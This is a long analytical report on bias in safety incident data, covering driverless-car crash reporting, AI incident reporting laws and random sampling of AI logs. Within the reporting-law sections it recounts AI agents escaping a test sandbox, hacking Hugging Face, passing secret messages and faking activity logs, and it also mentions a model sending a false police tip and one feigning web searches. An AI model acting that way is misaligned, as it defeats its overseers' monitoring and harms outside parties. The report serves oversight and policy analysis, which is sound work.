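A more serious weakness of the written accounts is that the operators write them. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency in a separate field on the form. The language model classified 240 of these crashes as too minor to report to the police, and for 237 of those 240 (46.3% of the 512), the written account didn't mention the police. This count of omissions is a minimum, because Jang didn't include accounts that omitted the police but described something else serious enough to report.

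The accounts also left out a recorded airbag deployment in at least 17.9% of such crashes and an injury in at least 7.5%. The companies may not have meant to hide anything, since they had entered these facts elsewhere on the same form. But a reader who read only the accounts would think the crashes were milder than they were.

The wording of an operator's account may also influence which vehicle seems to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The language model, given only the operator's account, classified seven of them the same way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main rear-end comparison.

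### Crashes that human drivers never report

Comparisons with human drivers can also be unfair to automated vehicles. Two drivers who scrape bumpers may leave without reporting it, but a driverless taxi's operator may have to report a similar scrape to NHTSA. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries to police.

Suppose that human drivers have five minor crashes per million miles, of which police hear about two, and that an automated fleet has four and reports them all. The fleet appears twice as dangerous as human drivers, although it has 20% fewer crashes. (Only the 60% is real.)

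Researchers can correct for this by raising the crash figure for human drivers. If police miss 60% of property-damage crashes, the true number is 2.5 times the number they record (1/0.4). If they miss 32% of injury crashes, the multiplier is about 1.47 (1/0.68). Researchers can instead leave the human figure unchanged and count only the automated-vehicle crashes that police reported or would normally have heard about.

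Waymo's researchers have used both methods. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. For the injury comparison, they multiplied the human rate by 1.47 to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 71%. The police-reported comparison includes only crashes that police recorded, for both Waymo and human drivers. It could still be unfair to Waymo if people are more likely to call the police after a collision with a driverless car.

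In *Rise of the Machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo vehicles with human drivers. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Jang reports that they found driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

This result depends heavily on which crashes researchers think police would normally hear about. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 21.6% of the crashes in one set of reports definitely or possibly met that standard. If the same share applies to the crashes behind the 68% figure, counting every reported crash would have made Waymo's crash rate about 1.5 times the human rate instead of about a third of it.

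But the judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about two-thirds of the reported crashes were police-reportable, instead of about a fifth. The facts missing from operators' accounts are unlikely to account for a gap that large. In Jang's full data set, adding the 237 crashes where police involvement went unmentioned would raise the reportable share from about 26% to 35%. A similar increase in the study by Teoh and colleagues would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 56%. These calculations are rough because the two studies cover different sets of crashes.

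Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on what the operator or the police decide to record. Di Lillo and colleagues, some of whom worked for Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same postal areas, and also found large reductions. The human data leave out crashes that drivers settle privately, which would make Waymo's advantage look too small.

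All of these studies concern Waymo, which publishes its mileage. They provide little evidence about operators that don't, and a company with a poor safety record has less reason to publish.

### California's disengagement reports

Before researchers had enough crashes to compare, many people ranked self-driving companies by their disengagement reports. California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the system gave up control or a safety driver took over. Journalists divided miles by disengagements and treated the company with the highest figure as the leader.

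Lin and colleagues point out that California's motor vehicle department did not design the reports for comparing companies. Developers tested on different routes and in different conditions, and the reports left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company could improve its figure by testing on empty suburban streets. California has since adopted wider safety reporting rules, which also makes it harder to compare reports over time.

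The ranking could also reward dangerous behaviour. A company that told its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would have ranked below one that told its drivers to wait.

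## What would mandatory AI incident reporting capture, and what would it miss?

Several governments require AI developers to report some of their failures, or soon will. These laws make it harder for a company to keep quiet about a failure it knows of. But the data will still leave out failures that the law doesn't cover or that the company doesn't detect.

### Who must report what

The table compares the rules in force or about to start in early December 2026.

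| Rule | Who must report | What counts | How fast | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
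| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | The same | Usually within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | National regulators | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
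| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Essentially the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | Essentially the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
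| US federal process (since October 2026) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Officials are still designing the process | Not settled |

All three state laws also give developers only 24 hours to alert the authorities to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

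- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
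- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can cover a failure that harmed nobody. This was deliberate. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

In the EU, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Article 73 was due to take effect that same month, but the EU has moved to postpone its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so regulators will probably receive few Article 73 reports before then.

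The US federal process has a weaker legal basis. Curi and colleagues report that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents immediately. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when a model escapes its limits.

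In October, three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer describes. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. The visa applications look like a control incident under this guidance, but they would not clearly meet any of California's four definitions. The guidance covers the most kinds of failure, but companies are free to ignore it.

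Older laws apply to some AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies listed in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require companies to tell people about leaks of certain personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if it leaked no data and affected no investors or consumers.

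### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The test measured the models' hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The agents escaped from their test environment onto the internet and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

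The public learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the state's reporting system, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. It had caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to catastrophic damage, so only the law's deception category could have applied. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but this is doubtful because the test was designed to measure hacking.

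About two weeks after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, though officials would still have had to decide whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether a failure is reportable can therefore depend on facts that emerge only from an investigation, and California's law doesn't require one. METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI let them. They examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

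OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that the AI Act required a report, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

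Soon after the Hugging Face breach, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had no such incidents. Meta later disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and Google confirmed, after a newspaper asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic searched its records and at first reported that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

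Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the states' definition. California must produce a yearly summary from January 2027. If developers report only what the law clearly requires, the first summary could count no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

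### How a duty moves the bias

A duty to report mainly makes developers disclose more of the failures they detect. Suppose a developer has 50 failures in a year that meet the legal threshold, detects ten of them, and would report one voluntarily. A well-enforced duty would raise the number of reports from one to ten, but the other 40 failures would still be missing because the developer doesn't know about them. Developers that detect a larger share of their failures would still look more dangerous, as carmakers with better data links to their cars can in US crash reports.

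Mandatory reporting can also miss incidents because of how the rules define them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a comparison of reporting in nine US industries, Wei and Heim (2025) cite research on state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

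An AI developer could argue that it doesn't have to report an agent's deception because the deception happened during a test designed to elicit it, or because it didn't materially raise catastrophic risk. Two developers with identical failures could make different decisions about reporting them. Their reports would then depend on how their lawyers read the law as well as how their models behaved.

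Short deadlines help only after a company has detected a failure. A Claude model sent a false homicide tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the Philadelphia police heard about it in early October. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, it would have run from late September, so it could have shortened the delay of more than two months by only a few days. A rushed first report may also contain mistakes. All three states require reports quickly, but California and New York allow developers to amend them later without requiring it, so early guesses could stay in the record.

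The state laws also cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, whereas the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Under the state laws, a hospital or bank that uses a covered model doesn't have to report the model's failures. The developer of a smaller model doesn't have to report failures either, even if someone connects that model to a power station.

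In California, every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify such incidents. Smaller developers therefore have fewer duties that would help them find incidents to report.

### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's deadline can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's rule stops a company from delaying a report by putting off its formal conclusion, but it doesn't address a company that never examines its logs.

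Requiring developers to report the incidents they know about can even discourage them from looking for more. In an invented example, suppose searching old transcripts would cost a developer $2 million and uncover four reportable incidents. Fixing the underlying faults would be worth $5 million to the developer, and each report would cost it $3 million in legal fees and lost business.

| Rule | Value of fixing the faults | Cost of search | Cost of four reports | Net gain from searching |
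|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $5m | $2m | $0 | $3m |
| Duty to report known incidents | $5m | $2m | $12m | −$9m |
| The same duty, with legal protection that cuts the cost of each report to $0.5m | $5m | $2m | $2m | $1m |
| The same duty, with an expected penalty of $10m for not searching | $5m | $2m | $12m | −$9m, compared with −$10m for not searching |

A developer with no duty to report looks for faults in its system and fixes them, but may tell nobody. A duty to report only the faults it knows about leads it to stop looking, so the faults remain and outsiders still learn nothing. Either legal protection or a duty to monitor would make looking worthwhile again.

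The example assumes that nobody else would find the incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, and a developer that expects victims to detect incidents has more reason to look for them first. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest when victims can't recognise the failure, as with a fake tip to the police.

A duty to monitor also makes an absence of reports more informative, because regulators then know that the developer has looked for incidents. Developers also need to keep their logs, because investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did from logs that have been deleted. The federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with, and the Hugging Face agents' faked entries show why this is important.

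Among the laws in force, the EU's comes closest to requiring developers to monitor for incidents, since Article 55 obliges them to track and document serious incidents as well as report them. California makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, but a developer could write an undemanding one. Monitoring is expensive for small companies, and searching customers' conversations can invade their privacy.

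### What mandates can do better

The main advantage of a mandate is that it covers companies that would otherwise not report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in a central FDA database because the law requires them to. This shows how much a regulator can come to depend on mandatory reports, but not what share of all device failures those reports capture.

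Mandates can also make reports easier to compare. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. With a common form and definition, developers would at least answer the same questions, but this helps compare their safety only if they also have similar monitoring.

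A third benefit is that companies can no longer learn from their competitors' disclosures while hiding their own failures. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. A company that has already disclosed an embarrassing failure has an interest in making its competitors do the same, but the request is still consistent with the argument that developers would share more if all of them had to.

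The prospect of having to report can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumers filed these complaints, so companies couldn't have caused the fall just by reporting fewer breaches.

### Candour and near misses

Voluntary systems can collect failures that fall below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting, as most failures often do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and there are enough of them to show patterns.

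A regulator could require companies to report near misses, but people tend to be more open when a report can't lead to punishment. Wei and Heim point out that a system for holding companies responsible and a system for learning usually need opposite designs. Holding companies responsible requires names and a regulator with power to act, while learning depends on people who aren't afraid to explain their mistakes. Many industries therefore run separate systems for the two.

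Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that very broad or vague reporting duties can lead companies to do the minimum, or to send so many trivial reports that officials miss the important ones. A developer worried about penalties might report every refused prompt and have its lawyers remove anything useful from the account of a real failure.

Good legal protections don't guarantee that companies will take part. Wei and Heim compare aviation's reporting system with a similar one for US railways. NASA runs both, yet only 23 of 800 railway companies joined the railway system, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be more like the railway companies, since they compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes.

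Although reporting is mostly voluntary, the FAA's records include an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots, airports and air traffic controllers can all report the same collision, and a bird strike rarely embarrasses anyone. When an AI agent escapes its developer's controls, there are usually fewer witnesses and the incident is more embarrassing.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Details of how they use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether confidentiality has made the companies more candid.

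### Hybrid schemes and safe harbours

Most researchers who study the problem recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose three channels under one national standard. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and journalists and members of the public could also submit reports. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. Gailmard and colleagues similarly suggest starting mandates with narrowly defined, severe events and leaving milder ones to voluntary reports.

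That division works well if the severity of harm is a good guide to an incident's importance. The Hugging Face breach fits it poorly because it caused limited harm but revealed a serious loss of control. A mandate limited to severe harm would have left the breach to voluntary reporting, and OpenAI could have chosen not to report it.

To address this problem, GovAI recommends that mandates cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In its September 2026 policy brief, it also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, better ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they did so and share the lessons with the industry.

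GovAI also recommends pilot schemes for safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed protecting developers from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

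If a safe harbour protects only the report, a victim can still sue using other evidence. If it covers the incident itself, a reckless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly. Even a narrow safe harbour could attract mostly reports of failures that outsiders were likely to discover anyway, as NASA's protections for pilots probably do. A trial would be a better test if officials could compare the reports with a search of the same companies' logs.

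### Reports from users and open models

A developer can't report what happens to a model after someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. It cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The paper proposes basing legal duties on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because the computing power used to train its model is a poor guide to them.

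Users can also notice harms that don't appear in a developer's logs, such as a wrong medical dose that somebody took. But few people complain to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Requiring AI services to pass serious complaints on to the government would probably collect more reports than a government website alone. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems.

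California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but their agencies only have to review reports from developers. Reports from the public would add their own bias, since people with time, confidence and good English are more likely to send them. They would also include many ordinary complaints and duplicates. They may be most useful for revealing kinds of failure that developers aren't looking for.

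### What no rule yet supplies

None of these rules requires developers to report exposure (how much a model was used) along with incidents. The state laws specify four facts for the reporting form: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't mention the number of agent sessions or the model version. Without those details, an analyst can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether a new version is safer than the last.

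No rule clearly requires an outsider to check whether a company reported everything it should have. Illinois comes closest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must hire independent auditors each year, starting in 2028, to check that they follow the law's framework requirements, which include identifying critical incidents. An auditor could discover that a company's monitoring is weak, but the law doesn't specifically require auditors to look for missed incidents, such as by reviewing a random sample of logs. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

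The public will also see very little of what companies report. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and all three states will anonymise their yearly summaries. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, but it prevents independent researchers from comparing developers, removing duplicates or checking how officials classified a case.

Even the yearly totals could change for reasons unrelated to safety. All three states allow developers to comply by following an equivalent federal rule if officials approve one. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California's law would not, so California's count could fall to zero because developers had started reporting to the federal government instead.

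## How could sampling replace volunteering?

Instead of waiting for someone to report a failure, an investigator can pick sessions at random from everything an AI system did in a month and check each one. Every session then has a known chance of inclusion, which doesn't depend on whether it failed. The FDA's Sentinel searches and airlines' analysis of flight-recorder data also avoid relying on volunteers, by checking every record in a defined population.

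### Why size doesn't make up for selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average in a data set lies from the true average:

*error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that the data set contains, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly a case's outcome is related to its presence in the data. The formula holds no matter how people collected the data, as long as they recorded the outcomes correctly.

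Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot and 1% of the conversations fail. Users share 1 million of them, and are half as likely to share a failure as a success. The shared set contains about 5,000 failures, so the failure rate appears to be 0.5%.

In the formula, *f* is 0.01, which makes the middle term √99, or about 9.95. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, *σ* is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. These two terms multiply to about 0.99, so a correlation of only −0.005 produces the error of half a percentage point.

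A random sample of *n* conversations has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. When *n* is 400, that is half a percentage point, the same as the error from the million shared conversations. The shared conversations are more misleading, though, because an analyst who treated them as a random sample would report 0.5% with a margin of error of 0.014 points. The margin for 400 random conversations would be about a full point.

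Collecting more conversations in the same way wouldn't help. If users shared 50 million of the 100 million and were still half as likely to share failures, the rate would still appear to be 0.5%, and that estimate would still be about as accurate as one from 400 random conversations.

Meng found a correlation of about the same size in polling before the 2016 US presidential election. It arose because Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, an estimate based on 2.3 million respondents, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one based on 400 people chosen at random.

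Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation close to zero. In a population of 100 million, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.0001, a fiftieth of the one in the illustration. Nobody can calculate the correlation from shared data alone.

### What happened to the vaccine surveys

Researchers could measure this error in 2021 because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting vaccinations while several surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

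| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten. The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

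Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, but they could ignore the invitation, and adults who didn't use Facebook never received one. Even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Household Pulse weighted for both education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

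The large surveys were off by only a few points in January, but their bias then increased, so they exaggerated the growth in vaccination as well as its level. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of states also agreed poorly with the CDC's, though the agreement had improved by May. An analyst who uses volunteered AI data to follow trends or rank developers could make the same mistakes.

A similar comparison in India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found an average error of 37% in a Facebook survey with about 25,000 responses, and 14% in a designed survey with about 2,700. The better design reduced the error but didn't remove it. Logs have an advantage over surveys because a sampled session can't be lost to nonresponse.

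### Random samples of logs

To sample logs, an investigator first defines the population, such as every agent session in March. The developer finalises a complete list of session numbers. Someone outside the company then supplies a random number that determines which sessions to draw, so the developer can't pick favourable ones. Reviewers judge each sampled session against a written definition of failure, and the share that failed is the estimated failure rate. If 100 of 10,000 sampled sessions failed, the estimate is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

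The developer would need to keep every log until the draw and record which model version produced it. This may be hard. The US government report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites workshop participants who said they had difficulty logging activity across systems spread over many machines.

The sample should also cover several weeks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's deployed models often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

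A sample with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share *p* of sessions fail, the chance that *n* random sessions include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an investigator who finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Random sessions, none of which failed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time to review them at five minutes each |
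|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million hours |

*The five minutes are an assumption for illustration.*

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Random sampling would probably miss very rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Road safety researchers have the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe crashes.

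Some catastrophes might happen only once, or only after a model gains an ability or tool it lacked when the investigator drew the sample. The investigator can't estimate the rate of such catastrophes from past sessions, however many they read, so developers still need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

### Searching harder where failures are likely

Stratified sampling can make better use of reviewers' time. The investigator sorts sessions into groups using information available for every session, such as whether the agent had internet access, then samples at random within each group and weights the results by each group's share of all sessions.

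Suppose 1 million of 100 million sessions look risky. Reviewers check 5,000 risky sessions and 5,000 of the others, and find 100 failures, all in the risky group. That group's failure rate of 2% implies 20,000 failures among its 1 million sessions, or 0.02% of all sessions. The 1% failure rate across the 10,000 reviewed sessions can't be applied to all 100 million, because risky sessions are overrepresented in the sample.

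The ordinary sessions account for most of the remaining uncertainty. By the 3/*n* rule, their failure rate could be as high as 0.06%, or about 59,000 failures, three times as many as in the risky group. An investigator who concentrates on the risky sessions must therefore still read many ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for studying failures too rare for their random samples, but it helps only if the investigator can guess where those failures are.

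In two-phase sampling, an inexpensive classifier labels every session, and people then review random samples of the flagged and unflagged sessions. In another invented example, the classifier flags 10,000 of 1 million sessions. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged sessions and find 300 real failures, which implies 6,000 in the flagged group. They also check 5,000 unflagged sessions and find five failures, which implies about 1,000 more. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.7%, compared with the 1% of sessions that the classifier flagged. The estimate for unflagged sessions rests on only five cases, so the classifier could plausibly have missed anywhere from 300 to 2,300 failures.

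Reviewers sometimes skip the unflagged group. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, a reviewer looked only at messages that the model had marked with the label being checked. This measured how often the label was right, but not how many messages the model had missed. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), a medical study, avoided this by drawing 300 reports at random from those labelled reportable and 300 from those labelled not reportable.

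At an AI company, the classifier would have to run on all the traffic, and reviewers would need access to sessions that nobody considered suspicious. Checking those sessions can take a very large sample. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for intrusions, its first scan left about 472 million unflagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing relevant, the rest could still include as many as 470,000 relevant transcripts.

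### Reaching organisations that don't report

Developers' logs don't show what happened after a hospital or bank acted on an AI system's answer. A fixed panel of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, could record this. An investigator would draw organisations at random from developers' customer lists, making sure to include small ones. Each member would log failures in the same way for a year or more. Members would stay on the panel even if they stopped using the product, because otherwise the panel would lose the organisations with the worst experiences.

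Developers would have to share their customer lists and change any contracts that prevent customers from discussing failures. The panel would also have to pay members or have legal power to require participation, because a panel that most organisations refuse to join is another group of volunteers. NYU Center for Social Media & Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming* makes a similar point about people who donate their data, who may be unusual in ways that researchers can't measure and so can't correct for. Keeping the same members makes it easier to measure change, although members may become more careful because they are recording their mistakes.

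If a reporting scheme already exists, an investigator can follow up a random subset of the organisations that didn't report. Suppose that a regulator asks 1,000 deployers about failures. Only 200 answer, with an average of four failures each. The regulator then inspects 80 of the 800 silent ones, chosen at random, and finds an average of ten. The estimate for all 1,000 is (200 × 4 + 800 × 10)/1,000, or 8.8 failures each, more than twice what the volunteers reported. (These numbers are invented.)

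Inspecting 80 organisations takes much less work than inspecting 800, so the regulator can inspect each one thoroughly. But it has to inspect nearly all of the 80. If half of them refuse, the remaining 40 are volunteers, and selection bias returns. AI companies would therefore have to let inspectors search their records, which few would do without a legal duty.

A completeness audit tests whether a company reported everything it should have. The auditor draws sessions at random from the company's logs, decides without looking at the company's reports which ones met the reporting rule, and checks whether the company reported them. If the auditor finds 40 reportable failures and the company had reported 30 of them, the company's reports are about 75% complete, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 87%.

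Finding those 40 could be the hardest part. If one session in 10,000 contains a reportable failure, the auditor would have to check about 400,000 random sessions. Stratified or two-phase sampling would reduce this number, and the auditor could also look for failures through customer complaints and security alerts. The auditor should compare the number of logged sessions with billing records, since a random draw can't find sessions missing from the logs.

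An auditor needs more than a transcript to judge an agent's session. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The recommendation is for investigations after an incident, but for a completeness audit, companies would have to keep the same material for sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

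### Who samples AI use now

Developers already estimate failure rates from their own traffic. Mengesha and colleagues took their 0.15% figure for suicidal conversations from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that an update cut undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement can greatly affect figures for such rare events, but gave no sample size or margin of error. OpenAI drew the data, defined the categories and did the counting, so outsiders can't check the results.

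Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe their sampling in much more detail. They drew uniform random samples from ChatGPT traffic between August 2025 and March 2026, about 1.3 million conversations. For each new model, they took conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This gave a predicted rate for each kind, which they could compare with the rate after release.

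The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. A developer that sampled only before release would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 20. Most of that error probably came from differences between the test set-up and the real service.

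The sample was random, but only within part of OpenAI's traffic. It excluded users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' applications built on OpenAI's models. Users' choices therefore still affected what the researchers could see. Some of the most sensitive conversations are probably in the excluded groups, and OpenAI can't assume that its models fail at the same rate in those conversations as in the sampled ones.

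Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test. Williams and colleagues also used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public opt-in collection, to make predictions for each of three models. These predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent researcher could therefore detect some large differences between models, but would need OpenAI's figures to check the predictions.

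Anthropic uses its Clio tool to analyse users' conversations, and publishes aggregate patterns to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite the developers' warning that Clio can't establish a user's intent with certainty, and describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Anthropic decides which conversations to analyse, and readers who see only aggregates can't check how Clio classified any particular conversation.

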